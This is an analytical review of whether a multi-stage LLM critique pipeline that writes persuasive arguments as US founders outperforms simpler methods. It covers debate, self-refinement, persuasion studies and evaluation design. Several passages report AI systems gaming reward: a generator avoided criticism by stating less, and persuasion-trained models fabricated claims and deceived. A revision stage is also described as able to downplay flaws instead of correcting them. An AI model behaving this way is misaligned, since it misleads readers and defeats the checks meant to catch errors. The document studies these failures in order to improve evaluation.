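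The system has two forms. In the one that needs less computation, three advocates per answer write their arguments in parallel, and the judge scores the combined case for each side once. In the other, a single advocate per answer argues over several rounds, responding to the opponent and to the judge's feedback. The debate ends at a length limit, or earlier if the gap between the scores stops changing. Of these debates, 58% ended by the second round, and forcing them to continue changed only 6% of verdicts.

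On a set of general chat questions, both forms agreed with human verdicts more often than a single judge did. GPT-4-Turbo played every role.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Average tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token.)

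It is less clear that the debate caused the improvement. When Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury, one juror without a persona agreed with people 72.5% of the time, the same as the single judge. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3%, and adding personas raised this to 85.1%. The larger jury accounts for 8.8 points of the 12.6-point gain, and the personas for the other 3.8. If the lone juror had read the advocates' arguments, those arguments alone did not raise agreement. A builder who wants most of the benefit could start with several jurors voting and no advocates.

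D3 also has a different task from the red team, because it judges two finished texts without revising them. It could therefore replace the final judge but not the Strategist. But one of its advocates would defend the original argument, whereas all three replies that the final judge sees in Chauhan's design argue for changing it.

### A trained critic and an outside check

*RLAC* (2025) also has one critic report one flaw, but adds an external validator that neither the critic nor the generator controls. The critic reads an output and names something that is probably wrong with it, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The validator, for example a program that compares the statement with Wikipedia, then checks whether the critic is right. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both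 models learn from these rewards over many rounds.

The mathematics behind this gives the best case for reporting a single vulnerability. Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a meets criterion c and 0 if it does not. The output meets every criterion exactly when

min over c of R(a, c) = 1

If a critic always found a criterion the output fails whenever one existed, checking that one criterion would be as informative as checking them all. This reasoning depends on the critic's skill and on an accurate check. Chauhan's red team has no outside check, and its skill is unmeasured.

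In tests on eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* training raised a small Qwen model's share of correct facts from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks. On programming benchmarks, *RLAC* training raised one model's average score from 50.8 to 53.2. A method that ran all the available tests reached 52.3, and it ran about 7.86 million tests during training, compared with 192,000 for *RLAC*.

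Two variations show that the validator's verdicts and the critic's training both matter. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the biographies became slightly less accurate than the untrained model's (0.607 against 0.619). When the critic stayed fixed while the generator learned, the share of facts that were correct rose to 0.825, but the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. The generator had partly learned to avoid criticism by stating less. On code, the fixed critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% after three rounds.

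Chauhan's generator does not learn from the red team, so it cannot adapt in this way during a run. A builder could still cause the same problem by rewriting the generator's prompt until the red team raises few objections. Software can also check only some objections against an outside source. It can look up whether a quotation appears in the founder's papers, but it cannot settle whether the risk of arms reaching hostile groups outweighs the benefit to industry. The pipeline could use a search to check the first kind of objection and leave the second for the Strategist to argue.

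### When criticism improves an answer

Finding a real flaw is useful only if the model can then fix it, and the evidence that models can do so is encouraging. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essays in law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. The models could revise their answers over five turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the requirements that the last answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

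The 98.4% figure is a best case because the same checklist was used for both feedback and grading. The contrast still suggests that finding the flaw is the hard part. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) gives a similar explanation for Self-Refine's smaller gains on reasoning tasks. Cai and colleagues caution that such failures are specific to particular models, prompts and tasks, and do not prove that models can never correct themselves.

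Criticism can also make a model give up a correct answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects by telling small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they had answered multiple-choice questions. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model then corrects, and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

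change = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy if a, the share it gets right at first, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. One Qwen model started with 66.0% right. With room for a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With replies limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

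The same formula applies to revising arguments. Suppose revision repairs 40% of flawed arguments and spoils 10% of sound ones. It then breaks even when 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, of the arguments are sound to begin with. If 60 of 100 arguments are sound, revision repairs 16 and spoils 6, but if 90 are sound, it repairs 4 and spoils 9. A red team is therefore most useful after a weak generator and can do harm after a strong one. The final judge can limit the harm by keeping the original argument, if it can detect when a revision is worse.

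These rates come from models with at most 8 billion parameters that were challenged without reasons on questions with one right answer. Chauhan's red team gives a reason, which could help the model find a real error or make a mistaken objection more convincing. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a related weakness in larger models. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview tended to stick to their first answers but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

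Even when the criticism is correct, seeing the old draft can make the new one worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models solve problems with and without an incorrect solution in the prompt. They chose problems that strong models solved only some of the time. Seeing the incorrect solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58.6% to 20.5% and GPT-5 from 91.1% to 84.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

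Labelling the solution as incorrect did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle whose solutions the researchers could compare step by step, attempts written with the wrong solution in view resembled it more than attempts written without it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers steadily improved it.

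All three of Chauhan's revisions start from the original argument, so they probably inherit its structure and most of its assumptions. This helps when the flaw is minor, because the revision can keep what was good. If the red team finds that the central premise is wrong, the generator could write a new argument from the brief and the objection, without seeing the old text. Cheng and colleagues found that removing or rewriting the wrong draft helped but did not restore full accuracy.

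Repeated revision may also strengthen a model's preference for its own output when the same model judges the results. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that this preference grows when a model trains on its own ratings over several rounds. The risk is small in Chauhan's pipeline, which revises only once and trains nothing. It would increase if a builder repeated the revision until the argument passed the final judge, because each round would favour the kind of text that the judge scores highly.

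### Replies that leave the flaw in place

Chauhan's Strategist can rebut an objection, reframe it as minor or concede it as an acceptable drawback, but it cannot withdraw a claim. If the red team finds that an argument quotes a treaty clause that does not exist, the Strategist can only defend the false quotation, call it a side issue or treat it as an acceptable flaw. The proper response is to delete the quotation and, if the conclusion depends on it, weaken the conclusion too.

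Reframing is sometimes fair. In the earlier illustration, 68 of the 100 objections were not real serious flaws, and it would be fair to tell readers that a minor point is minor. But the Strategist can write the same kind of reply to the 32 that were. If the objection is that exported arms may reach hostile groups, a paragraph on industrial strength may draw attention away from the risk without reducing it. A concession at least states the risk, but it answers the objection only if the argument gives some reason to think the benefits are greater.

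The final judge may score the less honest repair higher. Suppose a version that withdraws a false claim gets 6 for persuasiveness and 9 for resilience, while a version that downplays the problem gets 9 and 7. With equal weights, the second version wins by 8 to 7.5. Its resilience score is also likely to be too high, because a judge that misses the flaw will not deduct points for it.

The arbiter's explanations suggest that an LLM judge can reward the appearance of candour. In all nine comparisons, the arbiter credited the longer pipeline's answer with acknowledging or addressing objections. It credited Hamilton's answer on arms sales with acknowledging the risk of harmful consequences "before dismissing it". It credited Madison's answer on annexation with authenticity because he admits to having had private reservations, although it had no documents to check that claim against.

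A builder could give the Strategist a fourth option, to correct or withdraw the claim. The builder could also give the final judge the original objection and instruct it to rule out any version that doesn't answer the objection before comparing the rest for persuasiveness.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Choosing the more persuasive version of an argument may mean choosing the less accurate one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far conversations with AI systems changed people's views on political issues and how accurate the systems' claims were. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated as accurate, but the factors that made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive prompt, which encouraged the model to use plenty of information, also reduced accuracy, especially for the most persuasive models.

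Specific claims can make a political argument convincing whether or not they are true. A judge that rewards detailed support without checking it will tend to favour an argument with ten claims, two of them false, over one with four true claims.

The pressure is stronger when persuasion is the goal of training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for how far they changed a reader's beliefs, whether by honest or dishonest methods, substantially increased bad behaviour, including fabrication. Some of the fabrication was deceptive, and some was hallucination, meaning false statements without any sign of an aim to mislead.

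Chauhan's final judge chooses among only four versions of one argument, so it exerts far less pressure than training does. It can still pick a version that contains a fabricated detail, and the pressure would grow if a builder generated dozens of revisions or trained a model on the judge's choices.

Neither experiment suggests that accuracy and persuasion must conflict. In the study of political conversations, further training on selected examples raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points with no clear change in persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments, combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded could improve both behaviour and persuasiveness. A critique pipeline could also aim for both accuracy and persuasiveness by checking the factual claims in each version and passing only accurate versions to the final judge.

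## Whether the whole pipeline beats simpler methods

Even if a critique pipeline improves on a single draft, a simpler method might achieve more with the same number of model calls. Chauhan compared his eight-stage pipeline only with the four-stage version.

### The Founding Fathers experiment

Both pipelines answered three questions, on arms sales, immigration and annexation, in the voices of Hamilton, Jefferson and Madison. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, filled every prompted role. The arbiter preferred the longer pipeline's statement in all nine pairs.

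| Question | Persona | Four stages | Eight stages | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales | Hamilton | 75 | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| Arms sales | Jefferson | 65 | 87.5 | 22.5 |
| Arms sales | Madison | 82.5 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Immigration | Hamilton | 72.5 | 90 | 17.5 |
| Immigration | Jefferson | 67.5 | 85 | 17.5 |
| Immigration | Madison | 72.5 | 90 | 17.5 |
| Annexation | Hamilton | 67.5 | 90 | 22.5 |
| Annexation | Jefferson | 67.5 | 90 | 22.5 |
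| Annexation | Madison | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| Average | | 71.7 | 88.3 | 16.7 |

The arbiter marked each statement out of 10 for structure, depth, support and justification, and rhetoric and style. The four criteria have equal weight, so the total out of 100 is 2.5 times the sum of the marks. For example, the shorter pipeline's Hamilton got 8, 7, 7 and 8 on arms sales, for a total of 75. On average, the longer pipeline led by 2.1 marks for depth, 1.8 for support, 1.6 for structure and 1.2 for rhetoric.

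If the arbiter had chosen by coin toss, the probability of a given pipeline winning all nine comparisons would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. A two-sided sign test also counts nine wins for the other pipeline, so p = 2/512, or about 0.004. Random choice is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the test does not rule out bias. An arbiter that always favoured the second statement it read, or the longer one, would also have produced nine wins. The test also assumes that the nine comparisons are independent, although they share three questions and one model. If only the three questions count as independent, three wins out of three give p = 0.25.

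### What else could explain the nine wins

In the published verdicts, the shorter pipeline's statement is always Argument A and the longer pipeline's is Argument B. Chauhan did not repeat the comparisons in the reverse order, which would have taken only nine more judgments. A preference for the second text may not fully explain the average lead of 16.7 points, but the experiment can't show how much of it that preference explains.

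The longer pipeline also used more computation, with 14 calls against 6. With 14 calls, the shorter one could have run twice and used the remaining two to pick the better statement. The statements may well have differed in length too. Chauhan does not report their lengths, but one verdict praises the longer pipeline's Hamilton for "extended argumentation" and another a detailed four-point strategy.

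The arbiter's bias towards answered objections is probably the most serious problem. Three of the longer pipeline's extra stages exist to answer an objection, so the arbiter is almost bound to favour that pipeline. Adding one sentence to the shorter pipeline's prompt, asking for an answer to the strongest objection, might have closed much of the gap without any extra stages.

For this reason, Chauhan ignored rebuttals when he read the statements himself, and he still found differences in substance. On annexation, the shorter pipeline's Hamilton recommended peaceful expansion through negotiation. The longer pipeline's Hamilton set out a plan with commercial treaties, shared infrastructure, political union and defensive alliances. On arms sales, the shorter pipeline's Hamilton called opposition treasonous, while the longer pipeline's weighed the risks. Chauhan's reading is better evidence than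 the arbiter's scores, but he knew which pipeline had produced each statement and had a thesis to defend. He also could not say confidently which pipeline imitated the founders' prose better.

The marks look coarse. Six of the nine statements from the longer pipeline got 9 on every criterion, which could be a halo effect or a sign that the arbiter avoids giving 10. Two of the arbiter's explanations also contradict its marks. It described the longer pipeline's Madison statement on arms sales as ahead on all four criteria, although both Madison statements got 9 for rhetoric. It did the same for Jefferson on immigration, where both statements got 8.

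Even if the longer pipeline's statements are better, the experiment can't identify the cause, because Chauhan never removed a stage to see what it contributed. The gain could come from choosing among three candidates, from the criticism, or from rewriting the text more often. He interprets the result as support for a general theory that language models reason better when a pipeline makes them search for an answer gradually, incrementally and sequentially. But almost any useful extra computation could produce the same scores. *Self-Refine*, which he cites, included a control experiment in which refinement helped beyond the benefit of generating several outputs, but he did not run one on his own system.

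Chauhan acknowledges many of these limitations, including the sample of nine, the use of a single model and the subjectivity of an LLM arbiter. He suggests a panel of arbiters to reduce biases towards length or position, and calls for a double-blind study with several outside experts. He also lists the unknown influence of the historical documents in the database, the comparison of only two linear designs, and the lack of a rigorous proof for the search theory.

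### How the critique missed Jefferson's mistake

In both pipelines, the Jefferson persona mistook the selection of skilled immigrants for a disguised form of hereditary privilege. The critique stages did not correct this error, and in the longer pipeline the persona even attacked the "aristocracy of talent" that the historical Jefferson had favoured.

The arbiter and Chauhan still preferred this statement to the shorter pipeline's. In its verdict, the arbiter praised the statement for conceding that political communities have authority over their borders and for citing Thomas Paine. These are merits in an argument about hereditary privilege, but neither brings the argument back to the question.

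One reason may be that, in Chauhan's description, only the Selector receives the question. Every later stage works from material that earlier stages produced, and even the arbiter's listed inputs are just the two statements and the rubric. Without the question, a judge can assess whether an argument is well constructed but not whether it answers what the user asked. Copying the question into every prompt would be an easy fix.

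That would not explain why the validator missed the contradiction with Jefferson's views, which it could have noticed without the question. But the same model wrote and scored the argument. If it associates Jefferson so strongly with equality that it overlooked his belief in a natural aristocracy when writing, it could easily overlook it again when scoring.

Chauhan offers a more charitable interpretation, that Jefferson is asking whether any government can set standards that identify talent, or whether such standards would become arbitrary and open to abuse. This is a reasonable objection to the policy. A good critique stage could have directed the argument to this objection and removed the attack on talent.

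### Experiments that remove the critique

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that criticism itself can help. In its pipeline, one model writes an answer, a second criticises it and a third revises it. In the control condition, the third model revises without criticism, so both conditions include a second attempt. Criticism improved the results on all five tasks, even when the critic had only 0.6 billion parameters. The average gains were about 10 percentage points for planning meetings, 8 for logic puzzles, 9 to 11 for speeding up programs and 5 for news summaries. The fifth task, writing a missing sentence in a story, used a different scale.

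The critic's call adds little computation when the other models are much larger. But each call was limited to 700 tokens of output, so a separate critic may have helped partly by giving the models more tokens to work with. The largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may find more of their own errors when asked to revise.

A larger critic made little difference. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's comments were not misleading, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. The model that revised the text mattered far more. With the largest generator and critic, revision left the result worse than the first draft in 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser. The researchers examined 50 failures by the smallest reviser and found that in 41 of them the criticism was not misleading, but the reviser damaged correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it.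 *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) similarly found that larger critics wrote better criticism but barely improved the revision. A builder who can use only one stronger model in Chauhan's pipeline should therefore probably use it for the Thinker or the final judge, which write the text, rather than for the red team.

Hu (2026) tested ARGUS, a pipeline that writes persuasive articles, which is much closer to Chauhan's task. ARGUS describes the audience's beliefs, plans an argument, searches for evidence, writes a draft and revises its weakest aspects. When Hu removed one component at a time, performance fell most without the revision stage. GPT-5.4, which had not written any of the articles, judged each pair in both orders. Three people also ranked anonymous, shuffled articles on 30 propositions, and ARGUS had a better average rank than all four simpler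 methods. This is good evidence that a pipeline with revision can improve arguments for human readers, though Hu did not match the methods' costs.

The results for Self-Refine, one of the simpler methods, depended heavily on the measure. In direct comparisons, it had a higher rating than a single prompt in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset. But Hu also had GPT-5.4 play a sceptical reader and rate, from 1 to 10, how far each article changed that reader's mind. Here Self-Refine and the single prompt averaged almost the same: 7.46 and 7.41 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 5.70 and 5.74 for Qwen3.5-Flash, and 7.26 and 7.35 for GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, Self-Refine raised the scores for factual accuracy on all three datasets and lowered those for persuasiveness.

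The human readers called some of the Self-Refine articles "correct but rigid". According to Hu, the LLM judges gave more weight to complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while people also valued narrative and naturalness. Chauhan's arbiter has criteria for structure, depth and support, so its scores may exaggerate how much better people would find the longer pipeline.

Two smaller results also favour critique, but only slightly. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers answer peer reviewers, and removing its checking stage lowered the score for rebuttal quality from 4.07 to 4.01. *Enhancing Multi-Agent LLM Output Quality Through Adversarial Critique*, by Kalra and Gupta, tested a separate critic that had three rounds to improve business plans, research proposals and software designs. The results scored 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for Self-Refine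 and 4.00 for a single call. A chain of specialised roles without a critic also scored 4.00, which suggests that extra stages alone did not help. The test used only 15 prompts and an LLM judge. Both methods without critique scored exactly 4.00 in every field, so the judge probably had trouble telling outputs apart.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these experiments give the critique pipeline more computation than the methods it is compared with. For questions with one right answer, a fairer comparison is majority voting, in which a model answers several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Most of the research that gives each method equal computation uses such questions and studies debate, in which several agents read one another's answers and revise their own.

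Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it lost its lead when the rival could combine several independent answers. Against rivals with several answers or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of multi-agent systems, so this average probably understates how well such systems do in the literature as a whole.

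*PACE* also has a useful rule for unequal budgets. A win is evidence for the multi-agent system only if the baseline used at least as many resources, and a tie or loss is evidence against it only if the baseline used no more. Under this rule, Chauhan's nine wins don't count as evidence for the full pipeline, because the shorter pipeline made fewer than half as many calls.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A placebo version of the debate, in which each agent read messages about a different question, still got 55.0% right, so most of the debate's accuracy did not depend on what the other agents had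 written.

Information theory gives one reason to expect little from such exchanges. Let Y be the right answer, S the material that all agents see, X the evidence that individual agents hold privately, and H the messages they exchange. Since the messages can depend only on S, X and chance,

I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X | S)

where each side measures how much the messages, or the private evidence, reveal about Y beyond what S already reveals. If no agent has private evidence, both sides are zero. Chauhan's critique stages do no research of their own, so they cannot add evidence about the question either. They can still improve an argument, because a model rarely makes full use of its material in one attempt. But so can any other way of spending the computation, and only an experiment can show which is best.

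*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting using 23 open-weight models. Three agents debated for three rounds, while the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Averaged over four sets of questions, accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the agents reread one another's answers. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Giving the agents eccentric personas lowered debate's average accuracy to 81.9%, though a historical persona that is part of the task may have a different effect.

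Agents may also do better alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents either debated or revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. On hard multiple-choice questions, revising alone was 2.7 to 6.0 points more accurate for all three models and used less than half as many tokens. Asking one agent for a longer, more careful answer also beat debate for all three, with less than a tenth of the tokens. But on hard arithmetic problems, one model got 58.8% right with debate and 43.5% with a longer answer.

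Some results favour more elaborate systems when methods use similar amounts of computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) allowed each method up to about 20 times the computation of one answer. Voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and a mixture of agents, in which models build on several earlier answers, 71.4%. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a model specifically to criticise answers. With this critic, a set number of cycles of answering, criticising and revising used computation more efficiently than three times as many independent answers. Both approaches produced the same number of outputs, since each cycle takes three. The result may depend on the critic's training, which Chauhan's red team lacks.

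### Equal-cost rivals for open-ended arguments

Voting doesn't work for policy arguments because no two drafts are the same. For open-ended text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline, which generates several independent drafts and then uses one call to read them all and select or combine them. If that call only selects, this is best-of-n selection.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, tested this kind of selection on 42 tasks, including a policy question about exporting autonomous weapons. A panel of three judges picked the best of three drafts, and the researchers compared that draft with a single draft by Claude Opus. When Opus had written all three drafts, the chosen one had a win rate of 51.2%, so selection barely helped. When Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each written one, the win rate was 81.0%.

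The second figure is too high because the judges that chose the drafts also evaluated them. With independent judges, it fell to 61.1%, so the lead over an even split shrank from 31 points to 11. Chauhan's experiment has the same overlap, since Claude 3 Sonnet chose the final version of each argument and then acted as the arbiter. His lead could also shrink with an independent arbiter.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also had a model blend the three drafts into one text. The blend won only 17.9% of comparisons when the original judges decided and 31.2% when the independent judges did. Chauhan's final judge works in a single reply and then selects one version, so it largely avoids the problems of blending.

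These results suggest that the validator in his pipeline may add little if all three candidates come from one model, unless the prompted stances make them different enough. But they also suggest that best-of-n selection from one model is a weak baseline on open-ended tasks. The critique stages could therefore beat it with the same compute, even though debate usually fails to beat voting on questions with one right answer.

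El Baff and colleagues tested the value of discussion directly on the critical-question task, trying 113 combinations of agents, personalities and rounds of debate or reflection. With Mistral, 73% to 74% of a single agent's questions were useful, compared with 76% for three agents without discussion and 78% for the best combination, which used three rounds. The number of agents had a significant effect, but the number of rounds had little or none. Because the 78% is the best result from many combinations tried on the same data, part of its lead is probably luck.

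The advantage of multi-agent systems is often inconsistent when people or several judges assess longer texts. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), six practitioners preferred the single agent's report in one scenario and the multi-agent report in the other. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) used four LLM judges to score answers to 120 health queries. One judge's average score was 1.80 out of 2 with the multi-agent system and 1.70 without it, but no judge found a significant difference in medical safety.

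### A decisive test

Cai and colleagues list evaluation at matched budgets among the field's central open problems. A decisive test of Chauhan's full pipeline would compare it with several alternatives, each isolating one possible cause of improvement.

| Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| A random candidate replaces the validator's choice | Whether selection helps |
| A general request to revise replaces the red team's objection | Whether criticism helps more than a second attempt |
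| The red team's objection comes from a different argument | Whether the content of the objection matters |
| The program picks a random version instead of the final judge's choice | Whether the final judge helps |
| One draft, with an instruction to answer the strongest objection | Whether a better prompt is enough |
| Many separate drafts and one selection | Whether best-of-n does as well |
| One stronger model at the same price | Whether a better model does as well |

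The last three need the same budget as the full pipeline. The builder should match total tokens rather than the number of calls, because later stages read long inputs. If the models have different prices, the builder should match money instead. An alternative that uses less than the full budget can use the rest for more drafts. It is hard to predict how a stronger model would do. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites research in which well-allocated extra computation let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but a critique pipeline may not allocate it well.

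Expert raters should read each pair of texts in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and all systems should have the same length limit. For this pipeline, the raters should include historians of the founding period and people who know the policy questions. They should see the question and judge separately whether each text answers it, whether its facts are right, how sound its reasoning is and how persuasive it is, because a single overall preference could hide another case like Jefferson's.

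The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the raters truly prefer the full pipeline 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

comparisons. A 70% preference needs only about 47, and a 55% preference needs about 783. With nine comparisons, a sign test would detect a 60% preference only about 7% of the time. Testing all seven alternatives also gives chance more opportunities to produce a false result, so the builder should either name one main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold and a larger sample.

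The 194 comparisons must also be independent. Five experts rating the same 40 pairs would give 200 ratings, but if ratings of the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to only about 91 independent ratings. Sixty-five questions in three voices would give 195 pairs, but answers to the same question may succeed or fail together, as Chauhan's two Jeffersons did. Using a different question for each pair would be safer.

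Expert ratings may still be too noisy to show whether the whole pipeline beats simpler methods. In *Insights Generator* (2026), twelve experts rated findings from two systems that diagnose problems in AI agents, without knowing which system produced each finding. The average ratings were nearly equal (4.25 and 4.22 out of 5), and the experts barely agreed with one another (alpha = 0.10). Yet when practitioners used the systems' reports to improve an agent, its performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with one system's reports and 16.2 with the other's. A test of critique pipelines should likewise measure some outcomes directly, such as how many false claims fact-checkers find in each statement and how much it changes readers' views.
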